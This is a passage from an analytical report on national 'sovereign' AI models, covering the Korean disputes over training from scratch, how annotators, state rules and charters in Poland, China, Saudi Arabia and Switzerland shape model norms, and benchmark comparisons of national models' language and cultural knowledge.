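where |a| is the square root of a₁² + a₂² + …, and |b| likewise. Lists in exact proportion to each other score 1 and unrelated lists score about 0 if their numbers scatter evenly around zero. Most weights in a language model do scatter that way. Two models trained separately from random weights should therefore score close to 0, and a value near 1 is strong evidence that one set of weights came from the other.

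Ko had compared layer normalisation weights, which keep signals inside a model at a steady size. These weights are an exception because they typically start at 1 and stay positive, so two lists of them look alike even if nobody copied anything. For example, (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, though their values vary differently. The Pearson correlation captures this difference by subtracting each list's average first, and is −0.5 for these two lists.

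Upstage answered on 2 January with a public session in Seoul. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs, intermediate versions of the model and a record of its errors, which began high and fell gradually, as they do in a model that starts from random weights. The company said only 0.0004 percent of its model's weights matched the Chinese model's, according to KoreaTechDesk, a startup news site. Kim compared Ko's method to calling one English dictionary a copy of another because both contain the same alphabet. Ko apologised publicly. The logs were the strongest part of the defence, since faking three months of consistent training records would be much harder than explaining away a similarity score.

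Naver's case was different because the matching weights were in its model's vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers the language part can work with. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports that an analysis shared among developers found a cosine similarity of 99.51 percent and a Pearson correlation of 98.98 percent between this encoder and the one in Alibaba's Qwen. A shared average could not produce the Pearson figure. Naver admitted that the encoder was Alibaba's.

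Naver defended its choice of encoder as an engineering decision. It said it had developed the language and reasoning part, the model's "brain", entirely in-house, and compared the encoder to an optic nerve. It added that it had its own vision technology and could swap the encoder later. Critics replied that an encoder also determines which parts of a picture matter, so it does some of the brain's work. *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*, in The Asia Business Daily, cites industry sources who said the encoder made up about 12 percent of the model's weights.

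The science ministry had not prepared for the question. A ministry official told the newspaper in early January that it had set no specific criteria for "from scratch" and that no global standard existed. On 15 January the ministry nevertheless disqualified Naver. Its test of originality had three parts, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*:

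- **Technical.** The team must train the whole model from newly set weights, with its own design, data and training process, even if it uses open-source tools.
- **Policy.** The country must keep control of the model, free of outside licence restrictions.
- **Ethical.** The team must be open about the open-source work it uses and follow its licences.

Naver failed the technical part. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said that a team could use an existing open model only if it cleared all the weights and retrained them on data it had secured itself. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) adds that Ryu knew of no attempt by Naver to ask beforehand, and that the judges did not consider Naver's written explanation because it arrived after the evaluation had begun. On points alone, only NC AI would have been eliminated.

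Ryu also said that Naver had used the weights unchanged, whereas Naver said it had trained the encoder further. The published figure of 99.51 percent slightly favours Naver's account. An exact copy would score 100 percent, and this score means the two sets of weights differ by about a tenth of their overall size, which fits some further training. Any such training made no difference under the rule, which concerned where the weights came from.

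The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reports that the judges criticised Upstage for not crediting the open-source models it had used, and SK Telecom on similar grounds, but lowered their marks instead of excluding them. Naver accepted its exclusion and declined to compete for the vacant place. The ministry promised clearer guidelines, and in the August round the ten outside experts also checked whether each model met a minimum standard of independence.

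Korean academics disagreed about what the rule should test. Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University told Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, that a model intended for core national infrastructure must not carry a risk of technological dependence. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University thought the ministry should look instead at the rights to change and run a model, since a country that can do both freely has the control it needs.

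Lee Kyung-jeon has the better argument when a component's licence is secure. A borrowed vision encoder has little influence on a model's answers about Korean history or politics, because the language part generates them, and Naver trained that part itself. But the published purpose of the contest Naver entered was to avoid foreign weights, and if the ministry had let Naver keep them, it would have found it hard to refuse other companies.

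### When suppliers change their terms

Alibaba has released many Qwen models under the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which the owner can't revoke. Some commentators on the Naver case warned that Alibaba might withdraw Qwen's licence, but this risk is often small for weights already published. The larger risk is that Alibaba keeps the next model closed, or releases it on worse terms, while the old one falls behind.

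Meta and Alibaba, which together supplied more than half of the disclosed bases in January, have both moved in that direction. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said its new Muse Spark model was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form, after internal tests put its biological and chemical abilities in a high-risk category before safeguards were applied. On 15 October 2026 Meta partly reversed course and published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which had additional safety training. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets many developers use the model for free. A government would need to check whether its own companies qualify.

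Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without releasing the weights, unlike its earlier flagship models, so foreign governments can rent the model but not adapt it. State programmes can still build on Alibaba's open Qwen models.

China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers the same day, before the rules were final.

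The exemption changes little for a country that has already downloaded Qwen. Future releases are less certain because they still need a licence, even if the process is simpler, and Reuters had reported in July that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. In a reassuring early sign, an account linked to Chinese state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

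Governments that avoid Chinese weights have had fewer strong models to choose from. Lambert (2026) estimated in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that more than 20 Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western one before Meta's release and another American release in the same week. The new American models cut the gap roughly in half.

Strong open models have also become harder to adapt. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, and a machine has to hold all of them in memory even though the model uses only 42 billion at a time. Meta says two high-end desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory can run it. Training it further takes several times that memory, because the software stores extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. A small language institute that could adapt a 9-billion-weight model on eight processors can't do the same with this one.

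### Weighing the two routes

A derived model is the better choice for a government that mainly wants good service in its own language soon. It costs a small fraction as much as a model trained from scratch and starts with reasoning and programming abilities that few national teams could match. Its builders can host it on their own servers and change how it behaves. Post-training can also teach it most of a country's norms, if the current evidence holds up.

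Training from scratch gives a team more control over the things that post-training can't easily change. The team knows which texts went in, designs the tokenizer for its own languages and sets the licence. No model supplier can stop it from making the next version, although it still needs foreign processors. The case is strongest for defence and other secret work, since nobody can yet inspect a foreign model's weights and rule out hidden behaviour. It is weak if the government expects text in a small national language to shape the model, because that text makes up a tiny share of the trillions of tokens used in training.

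A government that trains a model from scratch and publishes it can also spare others the expense. CNAS reports that Ticino's translation model, built on Apertus, handles the canton's confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout. Apertus is weaker overall than the leading open models, but a government that builds on it, unlike one that builds on Llama or Qwen, doesn't depend on unpublished training text.

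## Who decides the norms a national model follows

If post-training sets most of a model's norms, the people who run that training have considerable power, and few of them hold public office. A ministry may announce that its model will reflect the nation's values, but linguists and hired annotators decide what that means in individual answers, and sometimes the training answers come from another country's model.

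Norms can enter a model at six points after pre-training. Builders write example answers for the model to imitate. Paid annotators rank several answers to the same request, and training pushes the model towards the higher-ranked ones. The annotators follow written guidelines on what to prefer. Refusal rules, applied through training or a separate filter, determine which requests the model turns down. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot's operator places before every conversation, can change the tone or forbid a topic. Finally, test sets influence which version the builders release.

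### One question on its way through a Polish model

*PLLuM* (2025) documents these steps unusually well. It describes a family of models that Poland's digital ministry paid for and a consortium of universities and research institutes made, mostly by adapting Llama and Mistral models. A user might ask one of these models whether same-sex couples should be allowed to adopt children, a question that divides Poles and has no correct answer. The paper does not report how the consortium handled this question, but the procedure it describes shows whose judgement would have counted.

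The consortium first collected 77,574 example answers, about half of which its annotators wrote or adapted. Most of the rest came from existing Polish data sets. The team limited answers written by other language models to 7 percent, partly because it did not want its own model to absorb their biases. If one of the examples dealt with adoption, its writer set the first pattern for the model to follow.

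The team then assigned annotators according to the type of prompt. About 60 percent of the annotators were outsiders hired through a company, and they saw only neutral prompts. Controversial prompts, which covered sensitive questions in Polish public life, went to staff of NASK, a state research institute, who had extra training in ethics and safety. The team wanted to spare outsiders distressing material and to have experts handle difficult cases. As a result, staff of a single state institute ranked the answers to every question the consortium considered contested. The data set has about 10,000 controversial or sensitive examples.

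A NASK annotator who got the adoption question would have seen four answers from open models, most of them built on models from the French company Mistral. The guidelines told annotators to rank answers by correctness and helpfulness first, and to break ties by fluency, safety, fairness, coherence and length. Annotators couldn't use correctness to rank a "yes" above a "no" on adoption, so the top answer would probably explain the law and the arguments on each side. An annotator who found all four answers poor could write a fifth, which was automatically ranked first. Software then turned each ranking into pairs of a better and a worse answer, up to six pairs for four answers and ten for five.

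Annotators had less freedom than this suggests. Each had to rate 100 samples that experts had already rated, and only those who agreed with the experts often enough could continue. Senior reviewers then looked for unusual ratings. These checks make sense for factual questions, where an unusual rating is probably wrong, but an unusual rating on adoption may come from one of the many Poles who disagree with the experts.

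The consortium had good reason to use Polish annotators, because models tuned only on its own Polish rankings did better than models tuned on English or mixed data, which sometimes wrote unnatural Polish or missed the Polish context. But the annotators were ranking answers written by other models. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025) reports that preferring replies from models trained mainly on English brought English grammar and style back into the Polish, including punctuation mistakes in emails that earlier training had removed. Attitudes could carry over in the same way, though the paper's finding concerns only language.

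When the team tested the result, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored the replies first. The team instructed it to mark a reply down for discrimination and for speech related to "controversial topics, political ideologies or sensitive issues" that might cause conflict. Taken literally, the second instruction penalises any reply about adoption, and penalises the blandest reply least. Human annotators reviewed selected scores and corrected those where the model had misread a case.

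The last stage is a program called Guard, which checks both the user's request and the model's reply. It uses word lists and three classifiers, for harmful, erotic and aggressive content. It can make the model rewrite an answer or replace it with a fixed refusal. An independent ethics board wrote 1,600 test items, 1,000 that the system should block and 600 that it should allow, and Guard handled about 94 percent correctly. The organisation that runs the chatbot chooses which filters to switch on and writes the system prompt.

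Foreign norms can enter a national model even at the safety stage. *PL-Guard* (2025) describes a Polish safety data set whose first labels came from Llama Guard, Meta's filter. Polish annotators reviewed and corrected more than 7,000 of them. Three people checked the first 100, and after that one person decided each case.

### State rules in China and a state builder in Saudi Arabia

China's government sets the norms itself. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect that August. Any service offered to the public in mainland China must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to subvert state power, undermines national unity, or discriminates by ethnicity, belief or sex. The measures also cover post-training,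 requiring developers to write clear annotation rules, train their annotators and check samples of their work. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator.

The public had a limited say. The regulator published a draft in April 2023 and took comments for a month. The final text kept the political requirements but was milder in places. For example, the draft required output to be true and accurate, while under the final version providers have to take effective steps to make it more accurate.

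In February 2024, the national committee for cybersecurity standards published a technical document with the working details. It lists 31 risks and requires a provider to keep at least 10,000 banned keywords and two banks of at least 500 test questions each. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in the first bank and at most 5 percent of those in the second. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss China. A separate test checks its answers against the 31 risks. This may be one reason researchers find evasive or official-sounding replies in Chinese models as well as refusals.

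The state sets the categories, but providers compile the keyword lists and question banks themselves, so they decide what falls into each category. A company that hopes to register its service has a strong incentive to be cautious.

China has since added rules without loosening those of 2023. Providers have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and a version of the technical document became a national standard that November. An amendment that added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. The 2023 measures do not cover a foreign government that downloads a Chinese model and runs it in its own country, but the model may still reflect the training that helped it pass these tests.

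Outsiders can learn much less about the norms of Saudi Arabia's ALLaM models, which the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, developed and aligned by training them on human preferences. Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched a chatbot based on ALLaM in August 2025. The authority's researchers have published a technical paper on the training method, but no charter setting out what annotators should prefer on religion, the monarchy or relations between men and women. Many private companies also keep such instructions to themselves, but the agency that sets ALLaM's norms is part of the government that users may ask the model to judge.

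### The Swiss AI Charter

The Swiss builders of Apertus published their norms in full as the Swiss AI Charter, dated August 2025. The charter is a little over two pages long and has eleven articles. Hernández-Cano and colleagues based it on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism, multilingualism and consensus.

Much of the charter would suit a chatbot in any country. Apertus should give accurate answers, refuse harmful requests and admit to being an AI. The most recognisably Swiss article, on collective decisions, favours consensus over winner-take-all outcomes, local solutions over central ones, and "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". A Swiss voter who wants rapid change might consider the preference for gradual change partisan.

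The team applied the charter with a method called Constitutional AI, which the American company Anthropic introduced. A language model scores replies against written principles, and the scores take the place of human rankings. The adoption question would have gone through the following steps:

1. Qwen3-32B, a model from China's Alibaba, sorted prompts into 72,698 controversial and 380,537 uncontroversial ones. In a test against 800 labels that volunteers from the two Swiss institutes had given to prompts, the team's best set-up matched the human judgement 73 percent of the time. The volunteers themselves agreed unanimously on only 52 percent of the items.
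2. Five models from the Llama and Qwen families wrote answers, some while playing a character based on the charter. An early version of Apertus added ten more.
3. Qwen3-32B received the full charter and scored each answer to a controversial prompt from 1 to 9, with an instruction not to explain. For uncontroversial prompts, an existing scoring model built on Llama did the marking without the charter.
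4. Training pushed Apertus towards the answers with high scores.

People wrote the principles, but Qwen, a Chinese model, applied them. The charter distinguishes between defending fundamental rights and taking contested partisan positions, but it does not specify which of these supporting adoption by same-sex couples would be, so that was left to Qwen each time it gave a score. The team checked the scoring by having Qwen make a good answer worse step by step and testing whether it ranked the versions correctly. This shows that Qwen can recognise a bad answer, but not that it weighs rights against neutrality as Swiss people would.

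The project has since used more models as judges. In slides from spring 2026, Schlag (2026), one of its leaders, described a range of strong open models scoring answers against the charter, still without direct human feedback. Using several judges reduces the effect of any one model's leanings, but not of leanings the models share.

After writing the charter, the team also asked 163 Swiss residents, recruited through an online panel and a university laboratory, how far they agreed that chatbots should follow each article. Among those with an opinion, 92.6 to 99.4 percent agreed, depending on the article.

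Hernández-Cano and colleagues conclude that the charter captures shared Swiss values. The survey supports only the weaker claim that hardly anyone objects to it. Respondents saw a finished text and could not propose changes. They gave one answer per article, so someone who liked consensus but not "careful steps" could not say so. They had no other charter to compare it with, and people in many other countries would probably also have approved of a chatbot that is accurate and prevents harm. When ranking the articles, respondents put reasoning from verified facts first and the article on collective decisions, the most Swiss of them, among the less important.

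A published charter still has an advantage over the Polish procedure. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal study, argues that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than the private choices of annotators. A Swiss citizen can object to a clause by number, whereas a Pole who dislikes how PLLuM answers would have to infer the norm behind the answer from thousands of rankings.

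Publishing the norms doesn't ensure that the model follows them. Ibrahim's *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (December 2025) reported that Apertus reproduced biases found in large commercial systems. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (September 2026) reported that users of Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, can now volunteer feedback that goes to the Apertus researchers. The project says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the new version draws on feedback from the first. Users who rate an answer give the researchers evidence but get no vote on the charter, though the team said in 2025 that it planned to open the text to other institutions and communities for revision.

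### When nobody chooses

If a programme only teaches a foreign model the national language, the model keeps its foreign norms. Further training on national text may shift those norms a little, as the Taiwanese chatbot's converted examples did by accident, but without anyone deciding what they should be. Involving citizens in only part of the process can have a similar result. Icelandic volunteers ranked GPT-4's replies, but OpenAI still set the rules on what the model refuses. South Korea's citizen panel could not give separate marks for values.

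The table compares the arrangements.

| Who sets the norms | Are they published? | Was the public consulted? | Can anyone contest them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: the state, by law, with companies filling in the details | The law and the standard are, but companies' keyword lists and question banks are not | Yes, on the 2023 draft | Users can complain about a service that breaks the rules, but have no practical way to challenge the political rules |
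| Poland, PLLuM: a research consortium | Partly, as criteria and a description of the procedure | Not as a public, though outsiders worked as annotators | Annotators could refer a case to ethics coordinators, and outsiders can retrain the open models |
| Saudi Arabia, ALLaM: a state authority | No public charter | No known consultation | No known procedure |
| Switzerland, Apertus: researchers, through a charter that AI models apply | Yes, in full | 163 residents, after the drafting | No formal procedure yet, but anyone can retrain the model or replace its system prompt |
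| A foreign model adapted only for language: the foreign developer | Depends on the developer | Rarely, and not the adopting country's public | Only by training the model further |

Openness and consultation do not always go together. China published draft rules and took comments on them, which the Polish consortium did not do. But complaints from Chinese users can only help the regulator enforce the rules.

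### How much of a person's values their country explains

All these arrangements assume that a country has values for a model to follow. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) of Ghent University tested how much nationality explains. They used the European Social Survey, which asked 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel about their values and opinions in 2023 and 2024. They put the same questions, in English, to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, 20 times each, and took each model's most common answer.

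They then scored how close each person was to each model. For one question the score is

1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

and a person's overall score is the average across all questions. The survey asks, for example, whether gay and lesbian couples should have the same right to adopt as straight couples, on a five-point scale from strong agreement (1) to strong disagreement (5). If a model agrees (2) and a respondent strongly disagrees (5), the score is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. Identical answers score 1.

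A respondent's country alone explained between 7.3 and 27.8 percent of the variation in these scores, depending on the model, and between 15 and 22 percent for eight of the ten models. Adding 15 personal characteristics, such as education, income, religion and age, raised the full range to between 27.8 and 42.8 percent. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because people don't answer surveys consistently, but much of it must come from real disagreement among people of similar background in the same country.

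Nationality still matters. The average score in Sweden was 0.09 higher than in Bulgaria, a larger gap than between any two groups defined by a single personal characteristic. On a five-point scale, that is almost half a step on every question. Wightman and colleagues also reweighted each country's sample to give them all a similar mix of ages, incomes, religions and other characteristics, and the gaps between countries hardly shrank.

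The result depends on what counts as a value. The survey includes 21 questions about basic personal values, which describe a person and ask respondents how much they resemble that person. On these questions, country explained much less for most of the models, and less than personal characteristics did. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about current issues may mainly pick up a country's political climate and media. If so, a national model would have most to gain from matching its public on the issues that parties fight over. A ministry that tunes its model on such questions is taking a political position, and public opinion on them can change within a few years.

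National averages also hide the people a model serves worst. Muslims had the lowest scores of any social group studied, and people who felt outside the ethnic majority or struggled on their income also scored below average. The researchers think questions about gender equality and same-sex couples may explain part of the gap for religious people, because most models refuse such questions or answer in favour of equal rights. Tuning a model to the average Swede would not necessarily bring it closer to the views of a devout Muslim in Malmö, and could move it further away.

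These findings come from commercial models answering in English, so they don't show how a national model would score. They do bear on an older dispute among survey researchers, in which Fischer and Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them, and Akaliyski and colleagues argued in 2021 that nations are strong cultural units. If a state wants its model to express national values, the Ghent results support a model that can describe several positions held in the country over one that expresses the average position.

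### Asking people what their values are

Sri Lanka has no official list of national values, and *LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026) tried to compile a list through a survey. It started from 51 candidate values. Some came from international questionnaires, and language models suggested others that seemed specific to Sri Lanka. The survey's 41 questions were online for 30 days in Sinhala, Tamil and English, and 205 people gave valid answers. The final list kept the 40 values that more than half of the respondents endorsed, including hospitality, modesty, patriotism and non-violence.

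Respondents made few of the decisions involved in turning the list into training data. OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini processed about 73,000 Sri Lankan news items from 2009 to 2023, a period that includes the end of the civil war and the Easter Sunday attacks of 2019, and assigned a value from the list to each item where one applied. It then wrote some 150,000 short scenarios, each with an explanation of how the situation supports a value. Google Translate produced the Sinhala versions. Three Sri Lankan annotators checked samples of 100 labels and 100 scenarios and mostly agreed with one another.

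The survey is weak evidence about a nation. Volunteers who answer an online questionnaire are not a random sample, and the researchers acknowledge that some ethnic and religious groups were small in the sample. They reported margins of error at 85 percent confidence instead of the customary 95 percent. For a random sample of 205 people, the margin would be about 5 points at 85 percent confidence and 7 points at 95 percent. So even with perfect sampling, a value with 53 percent support might lack a majority in the country.

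The majority rule is a bigger problem. Sinhalese people make up about three-quarters of Sri Lanka's population. In a perfectly representative survey, a value that 70 percent of them endorsed and nobody else did would have 52.5 percent support and make the list. A value that every Tamil and Muslim endorsed, along with a quarter of the Sinhalese, would have only about 44 percent and be left out. Muthugala and colleagues considered a stricter threshold, such as two-thirds, but rejected it because it might remove values that are widely held but differ between groups. A higher threshold would make it harder for the largest group to set the list alone, but it wouldn't help a value that mainly minorities hold. The survey included Tamil, an official language, but the training and test data leave it out. The researchers say they will add it later.

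Training on the scenarios had mixed effects. On a test of 1,000 questions about which of two statements is justifiable, a small Qwen model's accuracy in Sinhala rose from 49 percent to 80 or 84 percent, depending on the training method. The accuracy of an Aya model from the Canadian company Cohere fell from 66 to 41 percent after training on the same data. The 31-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 scored 96 percent in Sinhala without this training.

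Gemma's score suggests that much of the list is not specifically Sri Lankan. Muthugala and colleagues acknowledge that many of the values overlap with widely recognised human ones, and telling the models that a question concerned Sri Lanka made little difference. The difficult cases are those where two values on the list conflict, such as authority and accountability. The training scenarios do not cover these cases, because every explanation shows a value being supported.

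In an American experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic and a non-profit partner invited about 1,000 people to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. A statement had to win broad agreement overall and consensus across groups with different opinions, which protects minorities better than a simple majority vote does. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* still calls the process a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants chose would govern everyone.

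The consensus test keeps the questions that most divide people out of the finished rules. Participants split over whether an AI should put the common good or individual liberty first, so the test excluded both statements. The model then handles such questions according to whatever it learned in earlier training. The test would probably also exclude statements about adoption by same-sex couples in Poland or Sri Lanka.

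The question of who decides also applies to whoever runs the survey. A laboratory at Tianjin University produced LKValues with co-authors at two Sri Lankan universities and elsewhere, and a Chinese state research programme paid for it. No Sri Lankan authority commissioned it. If a ministry in Colombo adopted the list, it would be using a foreign-funded definition of its own country's values.

### Minority languages

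Adding a language to a national model doesn't give its speakers a say in the model's norms. Spain's plan for language technology covers the regional languages that are official alongside Spanish, but the central government controls the budget. A model built under the plan could answer in fluent Catalan while treating Catalan independence as the central government does. But Catalonia's regional government can pay for its own text and annotators, and since 2020 it has backed Aina, a language technology project at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center.

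Romansh has a smaller community but an organisation that speaks for it. The Swiss team trained Apertus on about 46,000 Romansh examples, and by October 2026 the model had become clearly better at translating into the language. The Romansh umbrella organisation, Lia Rumantscha, says its own translation system contributed to the improvement (*Lia Rumantscha*, persoenlich.com). It helped with vocabulary and grammar, and Apertus follows the same charter in Romansh as in German.

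Romani speakers have no state, and some don't want language models to know Romani. Kayser-Bril reports that a model fluent in Romani, which no government funded, raised fears that police could use it to eavesdrop on Roma people and step up policing. He places these fears in a longer history of governments using language policy to control populations, as when Moscow imposed the Cyrillic alphabet on Soviet languages in the 1930s. A programme that consults Romani speakers only on how good the model's Romani should be doesn't ask whether they want the state to have such a model.

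### The state's line and the company's

Critics of sovereign models worry that a government will use its model to impose its own views. China already does so by law, but democracies are developing some of the same tools. PLLuM's consortium filtered out Russian and Belarusian texts that it judged biased or propagandistic, and kept translated Polish texts that conveyed Polish historical and political views. Few Poles would object to the first choice while Russia is at war with their neighbour. But together the two choices give the model a national point of view, and a later government could define propaganda more broadly.

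That government could add a new category of forbidden content without retraining any existing model or taking the service offline. The consortium designed Guard so that operators can do this by training a small classifier and switching it on in a settings file. *PLLuM* gives political persuasion as an example of such a category. Users would see only that the chatbot had started to decline certain questions.

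Supporters of sovereign models answer that somebody always decides the norms, and that without a national model it will be a foreign company. Lu and colleagues point out that the leading suppliers work under other countries' laws, with different governance norms and commercial incentives. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026) calls a public alternative to corporate AI essential if the technology is to benefit democracy, and presents Apertus as a big step towards one. The Ghent results give these arguments some support, since the commercial models came closest to the views of better-off, better-educated people in northern and central Europe.

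Companies can be open about their norms too. Anthropic published the principles behind its early models, including many that drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while Saudi Arabia has published nothing comparable for ALLaM. Foreign ownership alone is therefore a poor guide to whether users can find out what a model has been trained to prefer.

How much each of the two worries matters depends on whether people can use a different model. In Poland and Switzerland a national model adds a choice, since a Pole who dislikes PLLuM's answer on adoption can ask ChatGPT and a Swiss citizen who distrusts ChatGPT can ask Apertus. China blocks the main foreign chatbots, so its content rules govern nearly everything that most people there can ask a chatbot. People also lose the choice when a government puts a model into its own services, as Ukraine intends to do with Syaivo, because they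 can't get those services elsewhere. A published charter and a way to appeal against its clauses matter most where people have no alternative. Switzerland has published a charter but does not yet have a way to appeal against it.

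## How well national models know the language and the country

Researchers can test fairly directly whether a model writes good Korean or knows Korean history, but whether its norms suit a country is partly a matter of opinion. Large foreign models have usually outperformed a country's own models on knowledge of that country. National training helps more clearly when the models compared are the same size, and in dialects and small languages that foreign developers neglect.

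### Ten models in six languages

Chae and colleagues at Seoul National University compared ten models released in 2024. Eight came from outside the United States, and GPT-4o and Meta's small Llama 3 served as the American baseline. The researchers collected 787 multiple-choice questions in six languages, mostly from naturalisation tests, school exams and civil service exams. They asked each model every question five times and averaged the results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the language they counted as each model's own in bold.

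| Model and developer | English | French | Chinese | Korean | Thai | Norwegian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, OpenAI | **100** | 98.1 | 81.7 | 87.6 | 72.7 | 95.0 |
| Mistral 123B, France | 99 | **95.2** | 67.9 | 57.2 | 56.4 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2 72B, China | 99 | 90.5 | **85.3** | 55.9 | 63.9 | 74.3 |
| HyperCLOVA X, Naver, South Korea | 85 | 90.5 | 54.1 | **71.7** | 46.7 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, Meta | **97** | 81.9 | 45.9 | 37.9 | 47.1 | 62.4 |
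| Ministral 8B, France | 92 | **86.7** | 55.0 | 33.8 | 35.2 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2 7B, China | 95 | 89.5 | **85.3** | 42.8 | 47.6 | 57.4 |
| Exaone 3 7.8B, LG, South Korea | 91 | 69.5 | 53.2 | **44.8** | 38.8 | 45.5 |
| Typhoon 8B, Thailand | 93 | 85.7 | 46.8 | 35.9 | **45.8** | 61.4 |
| Nordic Llama 3 8B, AI Sweden | 83 | 73.3 | 30.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 | **61.4** |

GPT-4o led in five of the six languages. It beat Naver's model on the Korean questions by 16 points and Thailand's Typhoon on the Thai ones by 27. The exception was Chinese, where Qwen2 72B got four more questions right than GPT-4o, but a version of Qwen2 with a tenth of the weights scored the same. The Chinese questions came from a public benchmark on which Alibaba reports its own results, so its developers may have prepared their models for such questions.

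Korean training did help, though. HyperCLOVA X beat the large Mistral model by more than 14 points in Korean but scored lower in every other language. Among the small models, Llama 3 and Ministral, which had no training in Korean, did markedly worse on the Korean questions than LG's Exaone, but Qwen2 came within three questions of it. LG's next model, with 32 billion weights, scored 75.2 percent in Korean, narrowly beating the 73.0 percent of a newer Llama with 70 billion.

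The Thai model, Typhoon, and the Swedish-built Nordic model are easier to judge because both started from Llama 3. Typhoon scored slightly below the small Llama 3 in Thai, even though SCBX, the company behind Typhoon, had supplied the Thai questions. The Nordic model scored slightly below the small Llama 3 in Norwegian. The exams therefore showed no gain in knowledge from adapting either model, though the comparison is less fair to the Nordic model, which officially supports Norwegian but comes from Sweden.

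Chae and colleagues found that models averaged 77.3 percent in their own language and 65.0 percent in the others, but the gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.108). The averages also mix easy and hard exams. The home-language average includes two American models' scores on the English questions, on which no model scored below 83 percent.

### What native speakers thought

The models gave advice on local customs and continued a passage from a well-known novel. Fifteen native speakers, two or three for each language, then rated the writing from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote it. For the advice on customs, GPT-4o scored 5.0 for cultural fit in Norwegian, compared with 1.8 for the Nordic model, and 4.0 in Thai, compared with 3.0 for Typhoon.

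The Korean results were closer. When giving advice, HyperCLOVA X scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on fluency (4.5 to 4.4) but lower on cultural fit (4.3 to 4.8). In the stories, it scored higher on cultural fit (4.7 to 4.3). With three Korean raters, one extra point from a single rater would produce that lead. Agreement among the raters was only fair to moderate.

Local training most clearly improved fluency. Typhoon scored 3.0 for its Thai, against 1.0 for the original Llama 3, and Exaone scored 4.3 for its Korean, against 1.7 for Llama 3. Fluent models could still make mistakes about the country. Exaone, for example, advised guests at a Korean wedding to wear traditional dress, which guests don't normally wear.

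Chae and colleagues also found that developers of home-grown models had often neglected safety, and that attempts to trick Typhoon and the Nordic model into harmful answers succeeded two to three times as often as with Llama 3.

### Why exams are a weak test of culture

Exams test what people can look up and study, and a model trained on the web has probably seen most of it. In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) reviewed existing tests of cultural knowledge and found that questions about history, geography or great writers do little to distinguish models. Any developer can get the same facts from the web.

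They were just as critical of tests that translate one list of questions into many languages and change the name of the country. One such list asked what Chinese people eat at Thanksgiving, which China does not celebrate. They also criticised questions such as what young Spaniards usually drink in nightclubs, which have no single right answer and encourage clichés. Both kinds of test tend to name the country, but a Portuguese person who asks a chatbot when the republican revolution took place rarely adds "in Portugal".

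The researchers therefore built their own test, Tuguesice-PT. Nine Portuguese students wrote questions and a separate team checked them, which left 327. Anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal should know the answers. The questions don't mention Portugal and avoid proper names, and the right answer must differ from the one a Brazilian would give. For comparison, the team also made a Portuguese version of BLEnD, the best-known translated test, with 232 questions. The models answered each question twice, the second time with an instruction to assume a Portuguese context. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

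| Model | Tuguesice-PT, question alone | Tuguesice-PT, with instruction | Translated test, question alone | Translated test, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8 | 60.9 | 51.7 | 53.5 |
| Llama 70B | 25.7 | 63.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 77.7 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.3 | 38.5 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| Llama 8B | 9.8 | 40.4 | 40.5 | 44.0 |

Gervásio is a version of Llama fine-tuned for European Portuguese. The larger Gervásio beat the original Llama by 14 points on the new test, but by less than 2 on the translated test. Branco and colleagues conclude that their test design better distinguishes a specialised model from a general one.

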